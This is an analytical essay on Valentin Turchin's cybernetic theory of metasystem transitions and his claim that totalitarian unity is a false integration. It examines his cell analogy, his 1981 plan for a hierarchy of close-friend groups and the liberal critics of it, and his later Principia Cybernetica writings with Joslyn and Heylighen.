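Turchin argues that integration and freedom are compatible mainly by comparing people to cells. When cells join into a many-celled organism, they go on exchanging matter with their surroundings and reproducing by division, and the life of the organism arises through these functions. Turchin calls the creative act of free will the "biological function" of the human being, and concludes that an integrated society should likewise preserve it as an "inviolable foundation". He and Joslyn repeated the comparison in 1989 in nearly the same words.

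Real organisms restrict their cells much more severely. In *Volvox*, a green alga that forms small hollow balls, about two thousand cells propel the ball and never divide, while about sixteen larger ones produce all the offspring. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, development produces 1,090 body cells, and 131 of them die on schedule. Most human nerve cells never divide after they mature. Cells with badly damaged DNA often destroy themselves, and those that escape the limits on division can form a tumour. The biologist Leo Buss argued in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987) that complex bodies could evolve only after mechanisms appeared that stopped some lines of cells from multiplying at the expense of the rest.

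A defender of dictatorship could use the comparison between society and a body, since cells have fixed roles, dangerous cells are killed and only a few cells are reserved for reproduction. Turchin comes close to a similar division of labour when he discusses the future of science. He reports that scientists are unlikely ever to exceed 25 per cent of working people, and remarks that the brain is also a small part of the body. Taken literally, this comparison implies that a society might need only a creative minority, which might work in closed institutes.

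The comparison has a more serious weakness. Turchin's argument requires the units to vary, but the cells of a body carry almost the same genes, which is a large part of why they cooperate. A mutation in a muscle cell is usually useless or harmful and disappears when the animal dies. The variations that matter for evolution pass through eggs and sperm, and natural selection works mostly on whole animals. If the same were true of people, innovation would come from rivalry between societies, and each society would do best when its members were alike.

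Immune cells are a partial exception. When an infection begins, some of them mutate their antibody genes at a very high rate, and those whose antibodies bind best to the pathogen multiply. The body gains a defence that no cell had before. These cells are the closest a body comes to Turchin's creative citizens, but they are free to vary only a few genes, and the unsuccessful ones die.

Elsewhere in the Manifesto, Turchin and Joslyn compare people to genes, which suits the argument better. They say that in biological evolution the genes vary and the bodies are experiments, so old bodies must die to make room for new ones. In cultural evolution the human brain is the source of variation, and its loss is "an evolutionary absurdity". By this comparison, a government that kills or silences people damages the part of the system that produces anything new.

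The cell analogy still shows only that a whole can gain new abilities while its parts keep some of their old activities, and that it may depend completely on those activities. A body would die within minutes if its cells stopped metabolizing. But when cells joined bodies, they kept their metabolism and lost the ability to divide without limit, and the analogy doesn't show whether human creativity is more like metabolism or unlimited division.

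### Arendt on isolation

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt used a similar image in "Ideology and Terror", a chapter she added to later editions of *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She wrote that terror presses people together until they seem to merge into "One Man of gigantic dimensions". But she thought these people had lost their connection to one another, because terror destroys the space in which free people deal with each other through laws, customs and conversation.

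Arendt distinguished isolation from loneliness. Isolated people cannot act together politically, though they may still have friends, families and satisfying work. Lonely people have lost these ties too and feel that they belong nowhere. In her view, a tyrant needs only isolation, while totalitarian rule depends on loneliness. During Stalin's purges, she wrote, everyone who knew an arrested man was in danger, so his friends hurried to denounce him, and a single arrest could destroy many friendships among people who were still free.

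Turchin mostly describes totalitarian unity as real but terribly damaging. People need to belong to something larger, and the state gives them a feeling of belonging, but in exchange they lose what makes them human. He comes nearer to Arendt when he describes a person who submits to everything because he believes in nothing. This person has realized that he is a slave and longs to be left alone, but dares at most to whisper it.

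If Arendt was right, totalitarian states fail even at integration. A ruler with 100 subjects needs 100 links to give each of them orders, while the subjects could form 4,950 links among themselves. A ruler who keeps the first 100 and cuts most of the others controls everyone, but very few of the subjects can exchange ideas. Turchin dismissed the anthill because it brings no brains into contact. By the same standard, such a state may look united, but it is less integrated than a free society whose members constantly argue.

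Arendt's account fits the Soviet Union of 1937 better than that of the 1970s. In a 1966 preface, she wrote that after Stalin it was no longer totalitarian in the strict sense. The citizens Turchin wrote about usually had friends, and often relied on them for medicine or shoes. They lacked independent parties, newspapers and unions, so in Arendt's terms they were isolated but not lonely.

There is also evidence against Arendt and Turchin's shared view that people without strong ties are the natural recruits of totalitarian movements. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), the economists Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied German towns before Hitler took power. People joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more clubs and associations per person, probably because club members recruited one another. But once in power, the Nazi leaders destroyed or took over the clubs.

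### Unions that began by force

Many large societies began with conquest. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that villages gave up their independence because stronger neighbours defeated them and they had nowhere to flee. Turchin's son Peter, who builds mathematical models of history, told Walker in *Why Societies Fall Apart (And Why the US May Be Next)* that warfare between societies, intensified by military technology, mainly drove the growth of large, complex societies. He was referring to *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022), in which he and his colleagues compared 17 possible causes. The best-supported explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

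A union that begins by force need not keep working by force, so the claim that forced unity leads nowhere can hold even if force built most large societies. Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866 after defeating it in a war, and completed the unification of Germany in 1871 after a further war with France. In the following decades, German universities led the world in chemistry and much of physics. The conquest changed who governed Hanover but did not stop its professors from doing new work.

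Peter Turchin also argues that a polity (an independent political unit) persists only while it maintains cooperation, particularly among its elites. War may therefore create large states that later survive through cooperation. The emphasis on elites is a reason for caution, since a ruling group whose members cooperate well can hold down everyone else for a long time.

In his chapter, Valentin Turchin expects each stage of integration to bring some external restrictions. He objects only to those that affect creative activity, so he would accept a tax or a speed limit. He also feared a society that would hardly need force, like the absolutely stable and happy one in the novels of Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley, and he knew that people sometimes join a totalitarian movement gladly. Coercion is therefore not enough to make a transition false, and not always necessary, because the important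 question is whether people can still do things that nobody has prescribed.

### How to recognize a false transition

Without a test for false integration, "false" might mean only that Turchin disapproved. The formal definition of a metasystem transition doesn't provide one. In Joslyn's version, a system starts with at least four subsystems, and a new level then assigns each to exactly one of at least two groups, with fewer groups than subsystems. An occupying army that divided four villages into two districts of two would meet this condition. The Principia Cybernetica text adds that a metasystem transition is by definition "a creative act" and that its causes must come from outside the system, "from above", but neither statement rules out unity imposed by a dictator.

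Turchin also did not object to central direction as such. In the same chapter he calls for "scientific control of society" and says that science claims the role of society's supreme judge and master. A reader might fairly suspect that he disliked the Party's control because he preferred control by scientists.

His answer is that there must be guarantees that no control structure is the highest one "finally and irreversibly". Scientists in charge of a society would have to be replaceable too. He compares evolution to a walk through a labyrinth, in which people who take the corridor on the right should mark the way back to the one on the left. They should preserve as many variations as possible, even in miniature, and perhaps try several solutions to every social problem at once. Turchin did not turn this advice into a test, but it suggests some signs that an observer could look for:

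| What to observe | Free integration | False transition |
|---|---|---|
| Where changes begin | Some begin with people outside the leadership | They begin at the top or come from abroad |
| Correction of the top | People can replace leaders and revise official aims while society carries on | Only a death, a coup or a collapse changes them |
| Rival attempts | Several groups try different solutions to the same problem | One solution has official approval and the others disappear |
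| Ties between people | People form lasting groups without permission | Every lasting group answers to the state |
| New abilities | The society keeps learning to do things it could not do before | Output may rise, but through more of the same methods |

An observer has to keep the last row, new abilities, separate from the first four. Those four describe how a society works, and Turchin's theory predicts that a society that does badly on them will later develop few new abilities. If the observer counted the lack of new abilities as part of what makes a society totalitarian, the prediction would again be true by definition. The observer should also choose the time period in advance, since almost every state declines eventually.

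Some of this can be measured with information theory, which Joslyn proposed applying to Turchin's ideas about freedom. The theory's usual measure of variety is entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of each alternative. Suppose a country's economists explain bad harvests in four ways, each in a quarter of their articles. The entropy is 2 bits. If censorship leaves 97 per cent of the articles with the official explanation and 1 per cent with each of the other three, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

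Entropy can mislead, because economists who chose their explanations by rolling dice would score the full 2 bits. Turchin wants people to select what works from the variation, so an observer would also have to check whether better explanations spread. Societies will get mixed results on tests like these. Under Stalin, nuclear physics would have scored far better than genetics, and a democracy at war might do worse than the same democracy ten years earlier. If "false" marks one end of a scale, the claim is less dramatic than calling totalitarianism an evolutionary dead end, but it is easier to check.

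### If mind and culture arose together

Joslyn objects that mind and culture arose together, which raises doubt about whether society fits the scheme of metasystem transitions. Single cells lived on their own before there were bodies, but people with fully human minds never lived alone before forming societies. Joslyn adds that the individual and the collective coexist in almost all species.

This affects the political argument because Turchin treats the creative individual as the unit that integration must preserve. He concedes in the same chapter that children who grow up among animals do not become "full-fledged people", and that spiritual values originate in society. Society therefore partly forms the person whose freedom he wants to protect from it.

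One reply is to treat existing communities as the units, since bands, villages and small states existed before the larger societies that absorbed them. But a rule that units must keep their old functions would then protect the independence of communities, even those that oppress their members, whereas Turchin wanted to protect individuals.

Turchin has a better reply in his account of critical thinking. In early societies, he says, norms of behaviour were as absolute for people as instincts are for animals. The norms changed, but nobody changed them on purpose. Later, people became aware that their wishes depended partly on themselves, and began to ask what they should want. Turchin counts this as a further metasystem transition. It came after culture, so Joslyn's point about timing does not apply.

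The totalitarian person seems to have gone back a step, because norms have again become something like instincts for him. According to Turchin, his main characteristic is that there are prohibitions he cannot violate. He would give his life for his country but trembles before his leader. He may kill because "it is necessary", and he never lets himself ask whether it really is. A state that produced such people would have removed a level of thought, even though it had added a level of administration. Turchin does not connect the two passages, but together they give "false transition" a definite meaning that does not depend on the cell analogy or on a past in which people lived alone.

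It remains uncertain how many people totalitarian rule changes in this way, because people who have stopped questioning look much the same from outside as people who have only stopped questioning aloud.

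## 1981–1986: Turchin's plan for free integration and its critics

Turchin argued against forced unity, so he needed a practical way for billions of people to join into one society voluntarily. He proposed one in the 1981 edition of *The Inertia of Fear* and called it socialism. Several Western reviewers concluded that he was not a liberal.

### Socialism as a set of desires

Turchin based his definition of socialism on a theory of goals. Joslyn illustrates the theory with a person who wants to move a hand to flick a switch, so as to turn on the light, read a report, be ready for a meeting and do well at work. Repeatedly asking why eventually leads to a goal that serves no further goal. Turchin calls the emotions that belong to such ultimate goals religious, and he defines a religion as a set of desires, whereas most definitions refer to beliefs, usually about gods or souls. By his definition,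 someone who believes in nothing supernatural can still be religious, and a socialist is a person whose highest goal is the good of society as a whole.

Joslyn explains that science supplies the beliefs, and ultimate goals only have to be consistent with them. For example, meteorology can undermine the ultimate goal of pleasing a rain god, because that goal depends on a claim about rain, but no measurement could undermine a wish to reduce suffering.

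Soviet Marxism combined these two things. The Party taught that Marx had discovered the laws of history and that socialism would necessarily follow capitalism, a doctrine it called "scientific socialism". Because the Party claimed to understand these laws, it could treat an opponent as ignorant or as an agent of a hostile class. But if socialism is a goal that people choose, nobody can be an expert on whether to choose it, and knowledge of history gives no party a right to rule.

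Soviet textbooks also defined socialism mainly by public ownership of factories and land. The definition that Joslyn quotes does not include ownership, so a government could nationalize every factory without making its country socialist in Turchin's sense. Some early Bolsheviks had already presented socialism as a religion. Anatoly Lunacharsky, later the first Soviet commissar of education, did so in *Religion and Socialism* (1908–1911), and Lenin attacked the idea fiercely.

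Turchin kept some ideas from his Soviet education. Joslyn points out that his concepts have roots in Hegel and resonate with Marxism. For example, Turchin described metasystem transitions using the idea that a large enough change in quantity becomes a change in quality.

### Why nobody can prove a supreme goal

In the last chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin illustrates the limits of science with an American philosopher's example of a traveller who cannot choose a train, however long he studies the timetable, because he does not know where he is going. A goal can only be deduced from another goal, and people who can change their own desires are free even in their "desires for desires", so the chain of goals has no natural end.

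One could object that human nature provides the goal, because everyone naturally wants knowledge, beauty, justice and love. Turchin answers by pointing again to children who grow up among animals, but these cases are weak evidence. Most of the stories are unreliable, and a child who grows up without human company doesn't learn to speak properly either, although humans clearly have an inborn capacity for language. An inborn desire for justice might also need a society to develop.

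Turchin's better answer is that people who call their present values natural leave no reason to improve them and defend them on a false basis. He compares them to a well-wisher who defends a peasant boy's dignity by claiming that the boy is secretly of noble birth. When the deception comes out, the boy is flogged. The well-wisher should have said that peasants have dignity too.

Turchin considers the creation of higher goals the highest form of human creativity, so a state that fixes the meaning of life for its citizens takes away the most creative thing they could do. His view also creates a problem for his own socialism, whose supreme goal is the integration of mankind. Since he says that anyone who claims to have solved the problem of life's meaning is lying, he would have to treat that goal as a proposal that others may reject.

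Joslyn reports that people receive most of their ultimate goals from their culture but are free to reject them. A medieval heretic was also free in that sense. Whether a socialist society would be free depends on how its institutions treated people who rejected its goal.

### V-bonds and v-groups

Turchin's institutions depend on a distinction between two kinds of tie. A person has m-bonds with people he merely knows of, such as strangers, acquaintances and celebrities. He has v-bonds with family, friends, lovers and colleagues with whom he is in close emotional or intellectual contact. V-bonds take a long time to form and maintain, and Joslyn puts the maximum per person somewhere between one or two and 100.

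Western societies already contain many institutions that depend on v-bonds, such as families. Most groups of colleagues also develop close ties eventually. Joslyn's list includes businesses and professional organizations that recruit by nepotism. Representative government depends on m-bonds instead. Voters know their leaders through the media, and a parliament consists mostly of strangers who work together for a few years.

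Turchin wanted to build the whole political order from v-bonds, in the following way:

1. Relatives and close friends form a v-group, in which every pair of members has a v-bond. It has to be small, perhaps fewer than ten people.
2. The group chooses one member by consensus to represent it at the next level.
3. Representatives of several groups form a new group and get time to develop v-bonds with one another.
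4. The new group chooses one of its members for the level above, and so on until a single group represents the population of the world.
5. Each representative remains a member of the group that chose her, so she belongs to two groups.
6. The members of any group can recall a representative from any higher level.

A representative in this system cannot avoid the people she represents, because they are her friends. They also know her far better than voters know a candidate they have seen on television, so she would find it harder to deceive them about her character.

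### How many close ties the president of the world would need

Joslyn calculated how many close ties a person would need to reach the top, to test whether anyone could have that many. Each level divides the number of people by *v*, the size of a group, so a population of *N* needs *d* = log *N* / log *v* levels. A person at the top belongs to one group at every level, with *v* − 1 companions in each, and so needs *r* = *d*(*v* − 1) v-bonds. For five billion people, roughly the world's population in 1986, and groups of ten, *d* is 9.7 and *r* is 87.3.

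The result depends heavily on the size of the groups:

| Group size *v* | Levels *d* | Close ties at the top *r* | Compared with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.9 | 55.5 | About 44 to spare |
| 10 | 9.7 | 87.3 | About 13 to spare |
| 20 | 7.5 | 142 | About 42 too many |

Twelve is the largest group size that keeps the total under 100. Smaller groups are easier on the president but put more levels between her and everyone else. Population size matters much less. Eight billion people in groups of ten would raise her total only to about 89.

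The number of levels must be whole, so 9.7 becomes ten in practice. Nine rounds of selection would reduce five billion people to five, who would form the top group. The president would have nine companions in each of nine groups and four in the tenth, or 85 altogether. Nine out of ten people would belong to only one group and need nine ties, so the limit is a problem only for people near the top.

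But the limit of 100 is probably too generous. In *Discrete Hierarchical Organization of Social Group Sizes* (2005), Wei-Xing Zhou, Robin Dunbar and colleagues found that people tend to form circles of about 3–5, 9–15 and 30–45 members, and that the larger circles are less intimate. A representative with 15 close ties could belong to three groups of five, enough for a village of 125. If 45 people count as close, she could belong to five groups of ten, and the hierarchy could cover 100,000 people, which is enough for a town council but not for a world government.

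Representatives could easily get around the limit by belonging only to their two most recent groups. In groups of ten, each would then need just 18 ties, whatever the population. But the president would have left her family's group long ago, and the people closest to her would all be politicians.

Time is another difficulty. Suppose a group of strangers needs two years to develop close ties. Groups at eight successive levels would have to do this before choosing a representative, so the five people at the top would first meet after 16 years. Each would represent a billion people, and they might not share a language.

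### Are close ties the creative ones?

Joslyn describes v-bonds as the most creative and productive ties. Granovetter had published evidence against this in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). He interviewed professional and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had found the new job through a personal contact, about 17 per cent saw that contact often, 56 per cent occasionally and 28 per cent rarely. He argued that close friends tend to know one another and so have mostly heard the same news, while acquaintances belong to other circles and hear different things.

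In a v-group everyone is close to everyone else by definition, so its members would soon run out of news. Representatives would carry ideas between groups, but an idea that started in one family could officially reach another only through a chain of representatives, any of whom could ignore it. Citizens would still need newspapers, books and casual acquaintances, all of which Turchin classes with m-bonds.

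Proving a theorem or writing a novel differs from finding a job, because people who work on a difficult problem for years often depend on a few trusted colleagues. Close ties may be better for developing an idea and weak ties for spreading it. Turchin's theory of evolution requires both, since a new idea has to spread beyond a circle of friends to contribute to culture.

### What consensus does to minorities

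Under majority rule, six members of a group of ten could choose one of themselves every time and ignore the other four. Consensus prevents this because any member can veto a choice. But members of a v-group may be afraid to use the veto, because they have to live with one another afterwards.

A young woman whose father expects to represent the family could vote against him in a secret ballot without his ever finding out, but in a v-group she would have to object to his face. The pressure on her would come from her family instead of the state, but she would face the same kind of choice as a Soviet researcher whose director wanted his signature.

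The political scientist Jane Mansbridge examined this problem in *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1980), a study of a Vermont town meeting and a crisis centre whose staff decided by consensus. She thought consensus suits people who want much the same thing, as friends often do. When their interests conflict, those who dislike quarrels may give way and everyone else may mistake their silence for agreement, so consensus protects confident minorities better than timid ones.

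It also gives them a great deal of power. In the old Polish-Lithuanian parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and in the eighteenth century foreign governments bribed deputies to do so. A v-group that fails to agree on anyone presumably has no representative, so one stubborn or corrupt member could leave the other nine without one.

Someone without relatives or close friends, who is lonely in Arendt's sense, would not belong to any group at the lowest level, and so would have no veto and no part in any choice. Ordinary elections are better for such people because they can vote without belonging to a group.

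### How much dissent would reach the top

Selection in stages can eliminate a large minority even when every vote is fair. The physicist Serge Galam analysed this effect in *Majority Rule, Hierarchical Structures, and Democratic Totalitarianism* (1986). Suppose people form groups of five at random, and each group sends a member of its majority party to the next level. A party with 40 per cent of the population will have a majority in about 32 per cent of the groups. In the next round it will win about 19 per cent, then 5 per cent, and in the fourth about 0.1 per cent.

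Turchin's rule of consensus avoids this, because the minority in each group can insist on someone acceptable to them. However, a group that needs everyone's agreement will often choose someone to whom nobody strongly objects. Suppose that 10 per cent of people hold an unpopular opinion, and that groups choose these dissenters half as often as they choose anyone else. The dissenters' share falls to about 5 per cent after one round and about 0.02 per cent after nine, so the top group would almost certainly contain none. If groups chose them only a tenth less often than others, about 4 per cent would remain after nine rounds.

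These figures are calculated as if dissenters were scattered at random. But friends often share opinions, so ten dissenters might form their own group and send one member to the first level. After that, they would have to win over people who disagree with them.

In Turchin's theory, nearly every new idea begins as the opinion of a small minority, so a hierarchy that selected agreeable people would be poor at recognizing new ideas. The damage would depend on the top group's powers. Inventors could ignore a group that only settled disputes between regions, but not one that distributed research money. Joslyn's account of the plan covers how representatives would be chosen but not what powers they would have, which liberals would probably have asked about first.

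### The soviets as a precedent

Russian readers already knew this kind of pyramid. Under the constitution of July 1918, villagers elected a local soviet (council), which sent delegates to a district congress. Further delegates were chosen through county and provincial congresses, up to the All-Russian Congress of Soviets. Voters had the right to recall their deputy at any time.

The soviets also differed greatly from Turchin's plan. They decided by majority, and most delegates were not close friends of the people who elected them. The constitution favoured towns over the countryside and denied the vote to employers, private traders and clergy.

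The Bolsheviks could control the pyramid of soviets without changing its structure. When rival socialist parties won elections to many city soviets in the spring of 1918, the Bolsheviks dissolved several of them, and in June they expelled the main rivals from the central executive committee. By March 1921 the sailors of the Kronstadt naval base were demanding new elections by secret ballot, and the Red Army crushed their revolt. Stalin's constitution of 1936 introduced direct elections, but with only one candidate on each ballot.

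The soviets therefore failed mainly because an organized party with its own police controlled them from outside. Indirect election made this easier, since a party that dominated the upper congresses no longer answered directly to most voters. V-groups might resist somewhat better, because it is harder to plant an agent in a family than in a factory meeting. But the higher groups would have only ten members each, few enough for a police force to intimidate quickly.

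Arendt still admired the soviets and similar councils. In *On Revolution* (1963) she argued that they had given ordinary people a place to act together until parties destroyed them. She liked the idea that delegates at each level would choose the next level's delegates from among people they knew. She also accepted that citizens who took no interest in politics would have no say, which would end general suffrage. Her example would do little to reassure a liberal, but it shows that a person could distrust mass elections and still be an enemy of totalitarianism.

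### What recall can correct

Turchin had written that no control structure should be the highest one finally and irreversibly, and his plan applied this principle by letting groups recall their representatives. Friends who find that their representative has grown arrogant or dishonest can recall her without waiting for an election or starting a revolution. They are likely to notice such a change because she still belongs to their group.

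Joslyn does not explain whether recall requires consensus. If it did, a representative could block her own recall, because she is a member of the group. If a majority were enough, the president's position would be very insecure. She belongs to ten groups, and if each had a 5 per cent chance of recalling her in a given year, she would have about a 40 per cent chance of losing her position. The people able to recall her would include a few relatives, whom a rival could bribe or threaten more easily than an electorate.

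Recall also doesn't remove the filter against dissenters, because any replacement has to pass through it too. A group can't recall a police chief or an economic planner who holds an appointed post outside the hierarchy. People who are afraid to refuse a signature will also be afraid to demand a recall. Soviet voters had a right of recall for decades, but in practice Party officials decided when to use it.

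### The charge that Turchin was "nonliberal"

Western reviewers objected more to the spirit of the plan than to its mechanics. In *The Institutionalization of Values*, Turchin (1982) wrote that he was surprised how many of them considered his views "nonliberal" and at odds with pluralistic democracy, and he quoted three. Joshua Rubenstein, in *The New Republic*, compared him to Solzhenitsyn and saw in his ideas "a fundamental distrust of conventional politics". David Paul Rebovich, in *Worldview*, acknowledged that Turchin advocated democratic rights but found "little affection for Western-style liberalism". Michael Scammell, in the London *Times*, stated flatly that Turchin disagreed with political pluralism.

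Josephson, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the book in the academic journal *Slavic Review*. Joslyn considered Turchin's position unusual because Turchin was both a Soviet academic and a dissident who condemned totalitarianism, but Joslyn did not call the position illiberal.

Rubenstein was right about conventional politics, since the v-hierarchy has no obvious place for parties, election campaigns or a popular vote, which are most of what Americans mean by politics. The comparison with Solzhenitsyn is partly fair. In his *Letter to the Soviet Leaders* (1974), Solzhenitsyn had suggested that Russia might need authoritarian rule for some time, provided it respected the law. In 1990 he proposed assemblies that voters would elect in stages, starting with small local districts, which is close to Turchin's scheme. But Solzhenitsyn wanted Russia to return to its own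 traditions and to Orthodox Christianity, whereas Turchin wanted to unite the world. Turchin had also asked the Soviet leaders for democratization in 1970 and had helped found an Amnesty group at considerable risk.

Rebovich's judgement also seems fair. Turchin blamed individualism, which many liberals regard as the best part of their tradition, for provoking totalitarianism. He defended free speech and free association because they help society develop. A liberal would usually say that people have a right to them even if society gains nothing. This difference would matter once someone claimed that a particular freedom was holding evolution back.

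Scammell's charge depends on what he meant by pluralism. Turchin was a pluralist about methods, since he wanted people to try several solutions to every social problem at once, but his socialism has one supreme goal. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that genuine human values conflict and that no single aim can reconcile them. He thought belief in such an aim had led people to sacrifice individuals on a huge scale, so he would have seen a danger in Turchin's socialism however kind Turchin was.

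Turchin could have replied, correctly, that liberals institutionalize values too. A liberal state forbids slavery and protects unpopular newspapers whether or not every citizen approves, so it is not neutral about how people should live. But it also lets people ignore each other's ultimate goals. A citizen can pay taxes, obey the law and care nothing for the integration of mankind. A religion whose members could leave and keep their civil rights would fit within a liberal society. Turchin's hierarchy would include everyone on earth, so he would have to explain what would happen to a family that declined to send a representative.

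### "Scientific control of society"

The reviewers could have found stronger evidence in *The Phenomenon of Science*, where Turchin calls for scientific control of society.

Turchin worried about the amount of scientific literature. By the 1960s journals had published about six million articles and were adding half a million a year. American estimates suggested that 10 to 20 per cent of research and design work was unnecessary because someone had already done similar work. Soviet examiners rejected 40 per cent of applications for coal-cutting machinery inventions as repetitious in 1946, and 85 per cent in 1961. Turchin concluded that scientists should study how to organize science. He wanted clear principles for planning it, or "plans for plans", because otherwise prestige and personal contacts would decide which research went ahead.

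Turchin then went further, arguing that nobody could organize science properly without also solving the problem of controlling society, because science had grown together with industry and both were inseparable from politics and ideology. Scientists could once ask for peace and quiet, like a hen sitting on her eggs, but now the chick had hatched and needed food. He thought it hypocritical for them to keep claiming that public affairs were none of their business.

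Part of this is a call for scientists to participate in politics, which took courage in the Soviet Union but would be unobjectionable elsewhere. The rest does not follow, because physicists depend on electricity and public money but can still do physics without anyone controlling society scientifically. Turchin also does not say who would exercise this control or how anyone could refuse it.

Turchin writes that science claims to be the supreme judge and master of society, but he immediately adds that it cannot choose people's goals for them. This makes the claim less damaging than it looks, since a technocrat would not normally leave the most important decisions to others. Yet even if people chose their goals freely, experts who alone decided how to reach them would have great power. They could reject almost any proposal as unscientific, just as Soviet officials did.

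A later passage in the same chapter is more troubling. Turchin says that people should cast aside traditional values that conflict with his evolutionary goal "as ruthlessly as we suppress animal instincts". He may have been thinking of a person examining his own conscience, and he expects those who refuse the goal to vanish without a trace, not to go to prison. Still, a government that took him literally would have an excuse to abolish whatever it considered backward, and Soviet readers had seen the harm that could do.

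Turchin's 1981 plan gives scientists no special authority. Representatives need the trust of their friends and don't have to pass an examination. This weakens the suspicion that Turchin simply wanted to replace the Party with the Academy of Sciences. A few years earlier he had distrusted personal contacts in the planning of science, but the plan makes them the basis for governing the world.

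## 1989–2000: the argument restated as the Soviet Union collapsed

Turchin's hierarchy of friends had a place for everyone on earth. In October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, he and Joslyn described a much closer union than this, which they expected most people to refuse.

### Human plankton

Turchin and Joslyn predicted that integration would continue in two dimensions. In width, existing cultures would grow into a world society with a world government. In depth, some people would connect their nervous systems directly and form "human super-beings". These people might become immortal, because Turchin and Joslyn regarded a person as a form of organization that could survive a change of material.

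In sections 18 and 19 of the Manifesto on the Principia Cybernetica site, Turchin and Joslyn argue that probably only a small part of mankind would choose to join a super-being. This integration "can only be free", it would demand sacrifices, and people differ in how much they want to live forever. The rest would live on as "human plankton". Turchin and Joslyn base this on biology, where large animals evolved without replacing simple life, and plankton and other primitive organisms still make up most of the living matter on earth.

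Yet the integrated part would ultimately control the universe, because nobody else could compete with it. Turchin and Joslyn give the example of a voyage to a distant star that takes ten to fifty generations. Mortals would never decide to go, because they would not live to enjoy the result.

The two sections protect the freedom to refuse better than the plan of 1981 did, since a family that declines to join carries on with its life. But a small group that controlled the universe would constrain everyone outside it, and Turchin and Joslyn give the outsiders no vote, veto or right of recall. They do ask people to preserve the species and the ecosystem, which might keep the outsiders alive but would not give them a say in decisions that affect them.

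Turchin's reason for valuing freedom also gets weaker here. If super-beings had better ideas than ordinary people, ordinary people's freedom would no longer be necessary for evolution. Immortality makes the problem worse, because a ruling group whose members never died would be hard to reconcile with Turchin's rule that no control structure should stay on top forever. Soviet mass terror, by contrast, ended when Stalin died. Rival super-beings might check one another, but they could also make agreements at everyone else's expense.

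So the Manifesto is compatible with Turchin's defence of freedom only at the moment when people decide whether to join.

### Why people are only partly integrated

Heylighen and the American psychologist Donald Campbell doubted that humanity would integrate so far. Their paper, *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995), appeared in a special issue of the journal *World Futures* that Turchin co-edited. They took a position between Turchin's and that of the control theorist William Powers, who denied that any control system exists above the individual. They accepted that societies constrain their members, but thought that competition among the members keeps the constraint weak.

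Suppose one member of a group gains *A*, and this changes the others' fortunes by Δ*F*. The group gains *A* + Δ*F*, which can be negative. For example, a tree that grows taller takes light from its neighbours, so they grow taller too. Each tree then gets about as much light as before, but has a heavier trunk to feed and falls more easily in a storm. No tree can stop growing taller, because its neighbours would shade it.

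Cooperation has a similar problem with free riders, who take the benefits without contributing. In a made-up example, ten villagers can each put 10 coins into an irrigation fund. Every coin produces 3 coins' worth of crops, which all ten share equally. If everyone pays, each villager gains 20. If one refuses, he gains 27 and the other nine gain 17 each. Whatever the others do, a villager is better off keeping his coins, but if all ten keep theirs, nobody gains anything.

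Cells and ants have largely escaped this trap. The cells of a body carry the same genes, and most worker ants are sterile, so the workers can pass on their genes only by helping the queen. People have their own children, so they have reasons to compete with the people they cooperate with. Heylighen and Campbell therefore call the human being a "profoundly ambivalent social animal".

Even among cells, close integration is rare. Heylighen and Campbell cite Leo Buss, who found multicellular members in 17 of 23 groups of simple organisms. Only three of the groups (plants, fungi and animals) developed specialized cells in more than a handful of species.

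According to Heylighen and Campbell, culture holds groups of people together despite their genetic differences. People tend to adopt the belief that most of their elders and peers hold, which makes each group uniform and different from its neighbours. A group whose beliefs encourage cooperation can then replace one whose beliefs do not. Turchin wanted both cohesion and originality, but on this account cohesion comes from people's readiness to think alike.

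Heylighen and Campbell offer a partial solution. When people share rules of conduct, they can do different kinds of work, because a blacksmith can rely on others to bring him food. Uniformity about keeping promises can therefore support variety in other things, but this reasoning would not justify uniformity in biology or poetry.

They also explain why they doubt Turchin's forecast of a world government. Rivalry with other groups favours villages, cities and nations whose members cooperate, though it also makes them hostile to outsiders. Humanity as a whole has no rival, so no such selection can improve a world government. Turchin could reply that people can now plan what natural selection once produced without a plan, but states can be free riders too, since each gains most when the others make the sacrifices.

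### The price of keeping order

Heylighen and Campbell compare four ways in which societies restrain selfishness. Each of them is costly or unreliable when it works alone:

| Kind of control | How it restrains people | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual monitoring | Members of a group punish anyone they catch breaking its rules | It works only while people can see one another |
| Internalized restraint | People obey out of belief, even when alone | It needs expensive rituals and weakens when beliefs diverge |
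| Legal control | Specialists write and enforce explicit rules | It needs police and lawyers, and its orders may not suit local conditions |
| Markets | Competition makes it unprofitable to demand too much | They can run into booms and busts, and they need law to prevent cheating |

The great religions relied on internalized restraint. Heylighen and Campbell suggest that ancient states buried so much wealth with their rulers partly because this made belief in an afterlife more convincing. A state whose citizens lose such beliefs must rely more on legal control, but "you cannot put a policeman next to every citizen".

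Legal control also suffers from delays and misunderstandings as reports travel up a hierarchy and orders travel down. If each of six offices passed on 90 per cent of a report correctly, only about 53 per cent would reach the top. Heylighen and Campbell argue that the upper levels should set general goals and leave the rest to the people below, but in practice officials add levels to create ranks and keep too much power for themselves.

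The analysis is general, but it fits the Soviet Union well. The state had closed most legal markets and persecuted the churches, and by the 1970s many people no longer believed the doctrine that was supposed to replace religion. Legal control had to do much of what markets and shared belief would otherwise have done. On this view, a totalitarian state would manage even routine business badly, whether or not it also ran out of new ideas.

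### Feedback and requisite variety

In March 2000 Heylighen replied to people who suspected that the superorganism was totalitarianism in disguise. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The superorganism*, he argued that the Soviet system lacked feedback, the most important part of cybernetic control. Planners sent commands down and paid little attention to their effects. They could not work out, for example, how many left shoes the population needed, a difficulty economists call the calculation problem. Heylighen thought the resulting inefficiency contributed to the Soviet collapse.

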